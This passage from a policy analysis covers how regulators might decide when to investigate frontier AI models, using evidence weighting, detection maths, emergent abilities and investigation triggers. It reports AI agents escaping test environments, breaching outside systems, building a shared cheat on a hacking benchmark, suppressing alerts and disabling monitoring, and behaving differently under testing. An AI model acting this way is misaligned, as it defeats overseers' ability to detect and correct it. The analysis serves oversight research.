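Officials had some grounds for asking developers about their agents earlier. Anthropic's Mythos had shown in the spring that models could have dangerous hacking abilities. By the end of July, according to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. This evidence did not point to a particular attack, but it justified asking every developer whether its agents had ever left a test environment. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it went back through its old runs. A letter in May would have come before the breach, but it might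 have led the company to start checking its runs sooner.

### What developers report

An official weighing a piece of evidence should ask what would have produced it if the model were safe. If safe models would often produce the same evidence, it means little, however alarming it sounds.

A developer's admission of a hack can usually be trusted, because companies rarely admit to hacks that didn't happen. A fairly safe model could still lead to an admission if the developer counts every minor slip as an incident, or if the agent was running without its normal safeguards. A follow-up letter to the developer can settle both points.

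A developer's silence is weak evidence that its model is safe, because a developer can be just as silent about a dangerous model. Australian officials heard nothing from OpenAI for 83 days after the breach, and the company itself may not have known about it for up to 54 of those days.

Judging developers by incident counts can also penalize those that search hardest. Suppose two companies' agents each misbehave once in every 100 million runs. The first company reviews eight billion runs and finds about 80 incidents. The second reviews ten million and has about a 90% chance of finding none. If it finds none, it looks far safer, although its agents misbehave just as often. A regulator should therefore never accept a count of incidents without asking how many runs the company searched and how.

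### Three investigators and six days

Outside evaluators can check a developer's account against its records. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, focusing mostly on one week in July. According to the statement reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions except where they said so.

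The investigators' findings are good evidence of what the agents did that week. They would have had to misread a great many messages to conclude wrongly that the agents had built a shared cheat. But three people can't search billions of runs in six days, so if they had found nothing, that would have been weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

Evaluators also have interests. METR wants companies to log incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings, and METR does this kind of work itself. A more serious worry is that developers choose which evaluators get access, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

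The FTC has put further pressure on evaluators by including METR in its inquiry. The agency may simply want METR's records, which would be useful. But some evaluators may publish less if alarming findings lead to a government demand for their documents. Ferguson's earlier demand to Media Matters led that group to report less.

### A worried employee

The AI Office now runs a whistleblower tool for reporting illegal conduct confidentially (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). None of the news stories about the 2026 inquiries reports that a whistleblower started one.

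Even a safe model will sometimes lead to a complaint. Suppose 500 people at a company know enough about a model to report it, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a sincere but mistaken report. Then there is a 39% chance that at least one will make such a report. So the mere existence of a complaint is weak evidence, especially against a large company.

An employee's report is much stronger evidence when it gives details that officials can check, such as the date of a test run, the name of the log and a description of what the log contains. A mistaken or spiteful employee will usually get such details wrong or leave them out. The AI Office should follow up a detailed report quickly even if everything else about the company looks fine.

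### Capability tests

A capability test can flag a safe model or miss a dangerous one, even though it seems more objective than a complaint. ExploitGym gave an example of the first problem. Once the agents had a universal cheat, a high score would have overstated their skill at the hacking tasks, although the way they got it was alarming for other reasons.

A model can also score well because it saw the test questions during training. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that other researchers have documented this problem and cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues on leaderboard manipulation. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

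Keeping test questions secret helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. It makes it harder to train a model for a test, but doesn't ensure that the test measures the right thing. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which developers train their models partly to score well on tests. When the testers made the questions private, the gap between test scores and users' satisfaction shrank on most tests but grew on a few.

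Their simulation also assumes that a developer's published score never falls, because the developer keeps its best result. On a test for dangerous abilities, a developer would instead be tempted to keep the result that looks least dangerous. Suppose the test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, and the developer runs it five times and reports only the mildest result. The reported result then reveals the danger only if all five runs catch it. If the runs' errors are independent, that happens 33% of the time, even though the developer has falsified nothing. An authority that wants to rely on a developer's tests should ask for every run, including abandoned ones.

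### When a company's research becomes evidence against it

Bonta's complaint quotes OpenAI's publications. In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

The first kind of evidence describes something OpenAI's agents did, so it supports suspicion of those agents. The second describes a trend, and would be just as true if OpenAI's current models were perfectly safe. It gives officials reason to think that dangerous models are more common, or harder to catch, at every company. The European Commission used such reports sensibly by asking about them.

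Published research is usually more careful than a press release, and other scientists can try to repeat it. But companies choose what to study and what to publish. A lawsuit that quotes an awkward finding gives them a reason not to publish the next one. If an authority promised not to fine developers for problems they report to it, it could extend the promise to problems they disclose in published research.

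### A regulator that sees only incidents

The simulation by Dave and colleagues, published in October 2026, includes a regulator in a position much like that of the real ones. It cannot see any model's true capabilities, only public test scores, incident reports and news coverage. It responds with gradually harsher measures, pausing between them. The simulation also includes six developers, 51 groups of customers, several kinds of investor and the media. In some runs, language models make the strategic decisions for developers, investors and the regulator.

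Half of the simulated incidents are minor, 31% are moderate, 12% are major and 7% are critical. These shares imply that a regulator that waited for a critical incident would see about 13 lesser ones first, on average. About one time in eight, it would see 28 or more. Its measures would then take time to work, because each simulated developer's safety spending in a given month is the average of its last three monthly decisions. Even if a developer reformed immediately, its spending would take three months to fully reflect the change.

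The paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. It studies secret test questions rather than thresholds for investigation, and the shares of incidents are assumptions. Still, these shares show why a regulator that acts on incidents should pay attention to minor ones. An agent that sends an unauthorised message does almost no harm, but it may have got past the same faulty control that will later let another agent into a hospital's computers.

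### What one alarm is worth

An illustrative calculation shows how much a single warning should change an official's mind. Suppose one frontier model in 200 is dangerous. A test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and mistakenly for 5% of safe ones.

Among 1,000 models, five are dangerous, and the test flags four of them. It also flags about 50 of the 995 safe models. So only four of the roughly 54 flagged models, or about 7.4%, are dangerous.

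This probability is far below the roughly 30% that American judges associate with reasonable suspicion. It is still 11 times the 0.67% that justified a $20 million evaluation in the earlier worked example. On the same assumptions, evaluating a flagged model would avert about $223 million of expected loss, but a rule that required a 30% chance of danger would forbid the evaluation.

The test makes a difference here. Before it, the chance of danger was 0.5%, slightly too low to justify an evaluation. If the test raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.1%, and officials can reasonably turn to another model. Even if it does raise an alarm, the chance is still well below the 22% needed to withdraw the model from sale.

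These comparisons assume that a dangerous model would certainly cause the $10 billion loss if nobody intervened. The evaluation would still break even if the chance of that loss were about 9%.

The starting figure matters just as much. One in 200 might be a reasonable guess at the chance that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, but it would be much too low for the chance that a model's agents sometimes get out of a test environment, since two of the leading developers reported such escapes within ten days of each other.

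With these numbers, officials would also see about 12 false alarms for every real one. Staff who have investigated ten harmless models may look less carefully at the eleventh. They should know the expected rate in advance, so that a run of false alarms doesn't persuade them the test is broken.

### Many warnings from one source

If a second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, a second alarm would raise the chance of danger from 7.4% to 56%. That is enough for reasonable suspicion, and most judges would call it probable cause.

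But the second alarm's errors must be independent of the first's. If the second alarm comes from someone who has only read about the first, the chance that the model is dangerous stays at 7.4%. Many cases fall in between. Suppose both tests use the same faulty scoring software, so that among models that set off the first alarm, 50% of the safe ones and 90% of the dangerous ones also set off the second. Two alarms would then raise the chance only to about 13%.

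The Hugging Face attack produced an announcement, an update, a technical report, an outside investigation, letters from attorneys general, a lawsuit and hundreds of news stories. Much of this material is based on what OpenAI recorded and chose to share. Repetition can also introduce mistakes. For example, Pennsylvania's press release says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, although the agents were in an internal test. An official who counted each document as a separate warning would become far too confident about details that come only from OpenAI's logs.

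Hugging Face's servers were a better second source, because a fault in OpenAI's logging could not have put false entries on them. But OpenAI contributed to the published account, so an investigator should ask for the original records. Services Australia's own staff made a similar independent check when they examined the portal and confirmed the flaw.

When a model has not yet attacked anybody, there is no victim to serve as a second source of evidence. An authority would have to create one by having a different team test the model, using the team's own questions and scoring software.

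## Capabilities that appear suddenly

Some of a model's abilities seem to appear suddenly, so officials may see nothing suspicious until it is too late. This is a problem if an authority has a second team test a model only after something has visibly gone wrong or somebody has spoken up, because that approach relies on signs of danger appearing well before the danger itself.

An ability may seem sudden only because nobody measured it while it was growing. More frequent testing solves that problem.

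An ability may also improve steadily and then cross a threshold where it becomes useful in practice. If a cyberattack has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole attack 11% of the time. At 95% per step it completes 60% of attacks, and at 99% it completes 90%. A modest improvement at each step can therefore turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually works. Testers who score only finished attacks may not anticipate this change, which they can predict by scoring the individual steps.

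The hardest case for a suspicion threshold is an ability that gives no earlier sign. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether this happens.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and gives dozens of examples. On simple arithmetic, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero, and the score jumped at 13 billion. The score of Google's LaMDA jumped in the same way at 68 billion.

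Experts could also be wrong about why a model failed. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later passed the same test without changing that design, mainly because it was much bigger. So one model's failure is fairly weak evidence that the next model will fail too.

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these jumps might only appear because of how researchers scored the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an all-or-nothing score can jump while the probability the model gives to each correct word rises smoothly. This is the same effect as in the ten-step attack.

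Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection that scores jump because the tests give no partial credit. On six tasks, they found that larger models improved on a finer measure before their scores rose. But the finer measure did not let them predict when the scores would jump, and they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where a lack of partial credit could not explain them.

Even if Schaeffer and his co-authors were right about every case, their argument would reassure forecasters more than the potential victims of an attack. A ten-step attack on a hospital does damage only if every step succeeds, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to potential victims.

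Later experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times on tasks such as addition, changing only the random starting conditions. Some models learned a method that worked on longer numbers than they had seen in training, while others of the same size did not, and few fell in between. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model at each size could have seen either a sudden jump or a smooth climb, depending on chance. The two groups remained distinct with a continuous score, so the scoring method had not created them.

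If frontier models behave the same way, a developer could train a model twice with the same recipe and get a dangerous ability only the second time. Nobody knows how large this effect is in frontier models, because training one of them hundreds of times would be too expensive.

Capabilities can also jump within a single training run. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to teach a small model to solve programming puzzles. At first the model could not solve them even with 128 attempts at each. After a warm-up that gave credit for partly correct programs, it still failed more than 99% of the time for about 450 training steps, then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

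*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation for such plateaus. When a model almost never succeeds, most of its few rewards come from lucky guesses, which teach it very little. Once the model starts to succeed for the right reasons, the rewards become informative and it improves quickly.

A safety test at step 400 that counted only complete solutions would have shown that the model could solve almost none of these puzzles. But partial scores had already risen during the warm-up, so anyone who knew to check them could have seen an early sign of the jump.

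Another possible precursor is the formation of a simpler component inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied how small language models learn to recognize and continue repeating sequences. A component that retrieves information about the previous word forms first. In 30 training runs with identical settings, the appearance of this component predicted when each model would gain the full ability, typically 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. A warning based on the model's overall error rate came only about 50 steps ahead.

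Howe then tried to make the method fail by using an artificial language in which the early component was useful for something else. The method gave false alarms for all ten models that Howe had prevented from ever gaining the ability. Requiring a second sign, in the model's behaviour, removed these false alarms. An authority using such methods would need to test them in the same way, on models known to be harmless.

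In Sun and Howe's experiments, something measurable changed before the ability appeared. But they had chosen the ability in advance and had a good idea of where to look. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers use "emergent" for any ability that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Those abilities are more worrying for officials because there may be no test for them yet. A suspicion threshold would miss abilities that have no precursor, which may be rare, and abilities whose precursors nobody is monitoring, which are probably common.

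### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented recent jump in frontier models' abilities is in hacking. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations in its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could secure their software first. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

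Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it already knows about. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

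The evidence on finding new flaws was much less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million of free use of the model, so people were searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that much of Mythos Preview's advantage might be that it wasted less of people's time on false ones.

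The jump was real, but there were earlier signs of it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points to capable models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi argued that Mythos fit the trend given its size and the time that had passed, but that hacking abilities had now crossed a threshold and become "quite scary".

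Mythos Preview crossed a practical limit in one of the UK institute's tests. It was the first model to take over an entire simulated network, called Cooling Tower, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

Officials therefore had reason to ask about hacking well before April, but they would have had trouble predicting when models would reach this level. An authority that relied on the trend would have been about seven months late. Old tests could also have misled it, because several of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were too easy for both models to show most of the difference between them.

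When the improvement happened inside Anthropic matters even more to an investigator. Epoch AI found that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, and that the version released to partners in April was much stronger. So much of the surprising improvement came between two versions of the same model, when only Anthropic and any testers it had invited could see it.

Epoch AI also has a general capabilities index, which combines many different benchmarks. A general index is a poor way to detect any particular danger, since a model could become much better at hacking while its overall score barely changed.

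### How long it takes to notice a change

Engineers who monitor machines face a similar problem, because making an alarm sensitive enough to detect a change sooner also makes it go off more often when nothing has changed. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) surveys the mathematics of this trade-off.

Let γ be the average number of days between false alarms while nothing is wrong. Let D be the average amount of information that each day's evidence provides once the model has become dangerous. The shortest delay that any detector can achieve is then roughly:

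delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

Here ln is the natural logarithm. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, credits this result to a paper he published in 1971. The result covers the worst case, in which the change comes when it takes longest to detect.

If D is 0.1, a typical day's evidence raises the odds of danger by a little over 10%, and these increases compound. To limit false alarms to one every 1,000 days, a detector has to wait until the evidence favours danger by about 1,000 to one, which takes about 69 days at this rate.

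A method called CUSUM comes as close to this limit as possible. It keeps a running total that rises with evidence of danger and falls with evidence of safety, and it raises an alarm when the total passes a set level. The total never drops below zero, so a long safe record does not delay the response to a new danger.

If officials lower their threshold and accept a false alarm every 100 days, the delay falls from 69 days to 46. Accepting ten times as many false alarms therefore shortens the delay by 23 days. If evidence at this rate had started to arrive with the release of Opus 4.6 in February, an alarm with a 69-day delay would have come after the announcement of Mythos Preview, while one with a 46-day delay could have come up to 19 days before it.

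The lower threshold would let officials act 23 days sooner, but it would also produce nine more false alarms for each model over 1,000 days. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how officials respond to an alarm. If each false alarm led to a $20 million evaluation, the extra ones would cost $180 million. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of becoming dangerous during those 1,000 days and would then cause $10 billion of harm a year until somebody stopped it. Acting 23 days sooner would avert about $630 million of harm if the model became dangerous, which averages to about $32 million given the 5% chance, so the lower threshold would cost more than it saved. If officials responded with a $200,000 letter instead, the extra false alarms would cost $1.8 million, and the lower threshold would be worthwhile as long as the answers helped officials tell real alarms from false ones.

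Better evidence helps more than a lower threshold. Doubling D from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the delay from 69 days to about 35 without any more false alarms. Lowering the threshold enough to get the same delay would cause a false alarm about every 32 days. An authority that can afford only one of these changes should usually choose more informative tests.

Evidence varies widely in strength. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's formula to detecting when a chatbot starts making things up. Each token (a word or part of a word) supplied about 3.5 units of information, so the theoretical minimum delay in detection was about 1.3 tokens. Evidence about a frontier model's rarest and most dangerous abilities is likely to be much weaker.

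### When no evidence arrives

If D is 0.01 and officials accept a false alarm every 100 days, the formula gives a delay of 461 days. That cannot be right, because the alarm would go off about every 100 days even if nothing had changed. The formula assumes that the time between false alarms is much longer than the delay, so it doesn't work when evidence is this weak.

When D = 0, the alarm goes off purely by chance. If officials lower the threshold, they will inspect more often, but at random times unrelated to danger. A fixed schedule would work better. If alarms arrive at random every 100 days on average, the average time between a new danger appearing and the next inspection is about 100 days. Inspecting exactly every 100 days would cut that to 50 days with the same number of inspections.

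The result is even worse under a legal standard such as reasonable suspicion, because officials need a specific fact about the model before they can act. If they have none, lowering the amount or strength of evidence required doesn't help.

The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev studied a version of the problem that makes use of the calendar. His detector starts with an estimate of how likely the change is to happen in each period. If α is the acceptable chance that an alarm is false and ρ is the chance of a change in each period, the delay is roughly:

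delay ≈ |ln(α)| / (D + |ln(1 − ρ)|)

The second term in the denominator is the contribution from the passage of time. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that when this term is much larger than D, the detector can ignore the observations and stop on a date fixed in advance, with about the same long-run performance.

Suppose a developer's newest model has a 1% chance each week of gaining a dangerous ability through further training. After 36 weeks, the chance that it has gained one passes 30%, even if nobody has seen anything suspicious. That is about what American judges mean by reasonable suspicion, the standard police must meet to stop someone. A sensible authority would examine the model by then, and much sooner if it had set its threshold by weighing the harm of missing a dangerous model against the burden of an unnecessary investigation.

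All of these formulas are optimistic. In one of Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulated examples, the simple version of Shiryaev's formula gives a delay of about 15 observations, but the simulated delay was nearly 19. Officials also have only a rough idea of how much each observation favours a change, whereas the classic proofs assume this is known exactly, as *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) points out.

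Lorden partly solved that problem by showing that a detector can estimate the size of the change as it goes along and still come close to the same limit in the long run. But somebody has to specify the possible kinds of change in advance. For AI, a detector can adapt to a model that becomes better at hacking than anyone expected, but it can't detect an ability that none of its tests measure.

### Triggers fixed in advance

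When evidence may not surface on its own, an authority can decide in advance what will trigger an examination. Regulators routinely inspect banks, for example, and the trigger is simply the date. Other triggers depend on how a developer trains a model, what the model can do, or how the developer is about to use it.

A compute threshold can trigger an investigation before a dangerous ability exists, and without anyone detecting a precursor ability first, because developers can estimate how much computing power they will use before training starts. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that such a threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and give evaluators too many harmless large models to examine. The forum considers it at best a first filter.

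In the older research on emergence, every ability for which Wei and colleagues listed a specific scale appeared in a model that used less computation than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. None of those abilities was especially dangerous, but there is no reason to expect dangerous ones to appear only above the threshold. Developers can also improve a model after its main training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later work can change performance substantially without any more computation in the main training run. An authority that checks a model only once, when it crosses the threshold, would miss these later changes.

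A capability threshold triggers scrutiny when a model reaches a set result on a test, such as completing a simulated attack on a company. This is closer to what officials care about, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that it has become the most common type of threshold in developers' own safety frameworks. It can cause a false alarm when a model passes the test but could not do harm in the real world, perhaps because it needs tools that few criminals have. Officials can also miss a danger if the test is so easy that it doesn't distinguish between strong models, if the model does not show its full ability, or if nobody has written a test for the relevant ability.

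Sudden improvement makes it harder to choose the capability level that should trigger an investigation. Suppose a developer's models normally improve by three months' worth of progress between tests, but a new one might also jump seven months ahead of trend, as Mythos Preview did. The trigger then has to be set about ten months of ordinary progress below the level that worries officials, or a model could pass both levels between one test and the next. If the jump were at the upper end of Epoch AI's range, the gap would have to be 16 months. This margin causes false alarms, because many models will set off the trigger long before they are dangerous.

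In an **if-then commitment**, a developer promises to take a certain step, such as adding a safeguard or pausing, if a model shows a certain ability. Agreeing on the response in advance saves time when the test result comes in and everyone is under pressure to release the model. The commitment fails in the same ways as the test it relies on. The developer also usually decides whether the condition has been met, and may interpret a borderline result in its own favour if it wants to release the model. A false alarm can do more harm than one from another trigger, because it may stop a harmless model instead of just starting an inquiry. An authority could reduce both problems by requiring the developer to report any result close to the line and having someone else repeat the test.

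**Review before internal use.** Most reviews take place before a model goes on sale, but the agents that escaped in 2026 were in internal tests or internal use, which the EU's AI Act may exempt. Reviewing models before a developer's own staff start using them would catch some dangers earlier. It would also produce many false alarms, because developers make far more internal versions than they sell, and most are unremarkable. If ten developers each started using a new version every month, there would be 120 reviews a year. At two expert-weeks each, they would occupy about five people full-time, which is feasible for brief checks but not for full evaluations.

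This review would still miss an ability that appears afterwards. The model that Sun and colleagues trained would have passed at step 400 and failed a few hundred steps later. For long training runs, an authority could require a developer to repeat a few automated tests at regular intervals and report any sharp rise in scores.

### What experts thought of thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports the results of a survey of 166 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The survey was conducted between September and October 2024. Respondents rated each statement about thresholds for advanced AI from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

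| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| Weak tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Developers should pause if they cannot add adequate safeguards after crossing a capability threshold | 0.83 |
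| Compute should identify models that need more scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as no release | 0.00 |

The experts separated investigation from restriction, much as the cost calculation does. They were fairly comfortable with using a crude trigger to start an investigation, but strongly opposed to using it alone to judge a model too dangerous.

Respondents from companies were less keen even on the closer look, rating it −0.17 on average, against 0.79 for everyone else. The exact gap is uncertain because they made up only about a fifth of the people who stated where they worked. Their reluctance is unsurprising, since companies would bear most of the burden of any false alarms.

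The experts also preferred testing before release (1.46) to testing during training (0.83). The case for that preference has since weakened, because models have done damage before release and Mythos Preview improved sharply between internal versions. Schuett and colleagues caution that their questions may have implied thresholds were desirable, and that they didn't ask whether thresholds were the right tool for any particular problem.

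### Suspicion, triggers or both

People who favour triggers alone can argue that triggers, like routine inspections, are predictable and hard to abuse. Unlike suspicion, triggers also work when no evidence has arrived.

Developers can avoid a fixed trigger, for example by training a model with slightly less computation than the threshold. An authority that relied only on triggers would also have to ignore an engineer's detailed warning about a model that had not met any of them.

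Acting on suspicion alone avoids these faults and needs fewer staff. Its supporters can fairly say that earlier models showed signs of what Mythos Preview could do, and that officials who paid attention to them could have asked about hacking in 2025. This argument is good for abilities that people already worry about, but much weaker for an ability that nobody has thought to test, or one that appears between two internal versions a few weeks apart. By the time a panel had written an alert and the AI Office had used its two weeks to respond, the developer might have released the model.

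Suppose that five of 100 models are dangerous. Suspicion leads officials to ten models, three of them dangerous, and a compute trigger picks out 30, four of them dangerous. Suppose also that the two methods make unrelated mistakes.

| Officials examine a model if it meets | Models examined | Dangerous models found |
|---|---|---|
| The suspicion test | 10 | 3 |
| The compute trigger | 30 | 4 |
| Either | About 36 | 4.6 |
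| Both | About 4 | 2.4 |

Examining every model that meets either condition finds an average of 1.6 more dangerous models than examining only on suspicion, but it takes about 26 more examinations. If each examination cost $20 million, and examining a dangerous model averted 30% of a $10 billion loss, the extra examinations would cost about $510 million and avert $4.8 billion. If the loss were $1 billion, they would avert $480 million, slightly less than they cost.

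Suppose all five dangerous abilities appear without warning. Choosing ten models on suspicion is then no better than choosing them at random. The ten have about a 40% chance of including at least one dangerous model, whereas the compute trigger still finds four of the five.

When both conditions are required, more than half of the models examined turn out to be dangerous, but the rule misses half of the dangerous models even with warning and nearly all of them without it. It would be a reasonable rule for deciding when to copy a model's weights, but a bad one for deciding when to send a letter.

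The figures are based on every examination costing the same, but a trigger could lead first to a cheap one, such as a day of automated tests on the developer's own machines. A worrying result would be specific evidence about that model, which officials could use to justify a full evaluation without waiting for an accident or a whistleblower. At $200,000 each, short tests of all 30 models above the compute line would cost $6 million, less than a third of the price of one full evaluation.

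Small models that neither reach a trigger nor arouse suspicion would still go uninvestigated. An authority could test a few of them at random each year, and if it kept finding dangerous ones, it would know that its compute threshold was too high.
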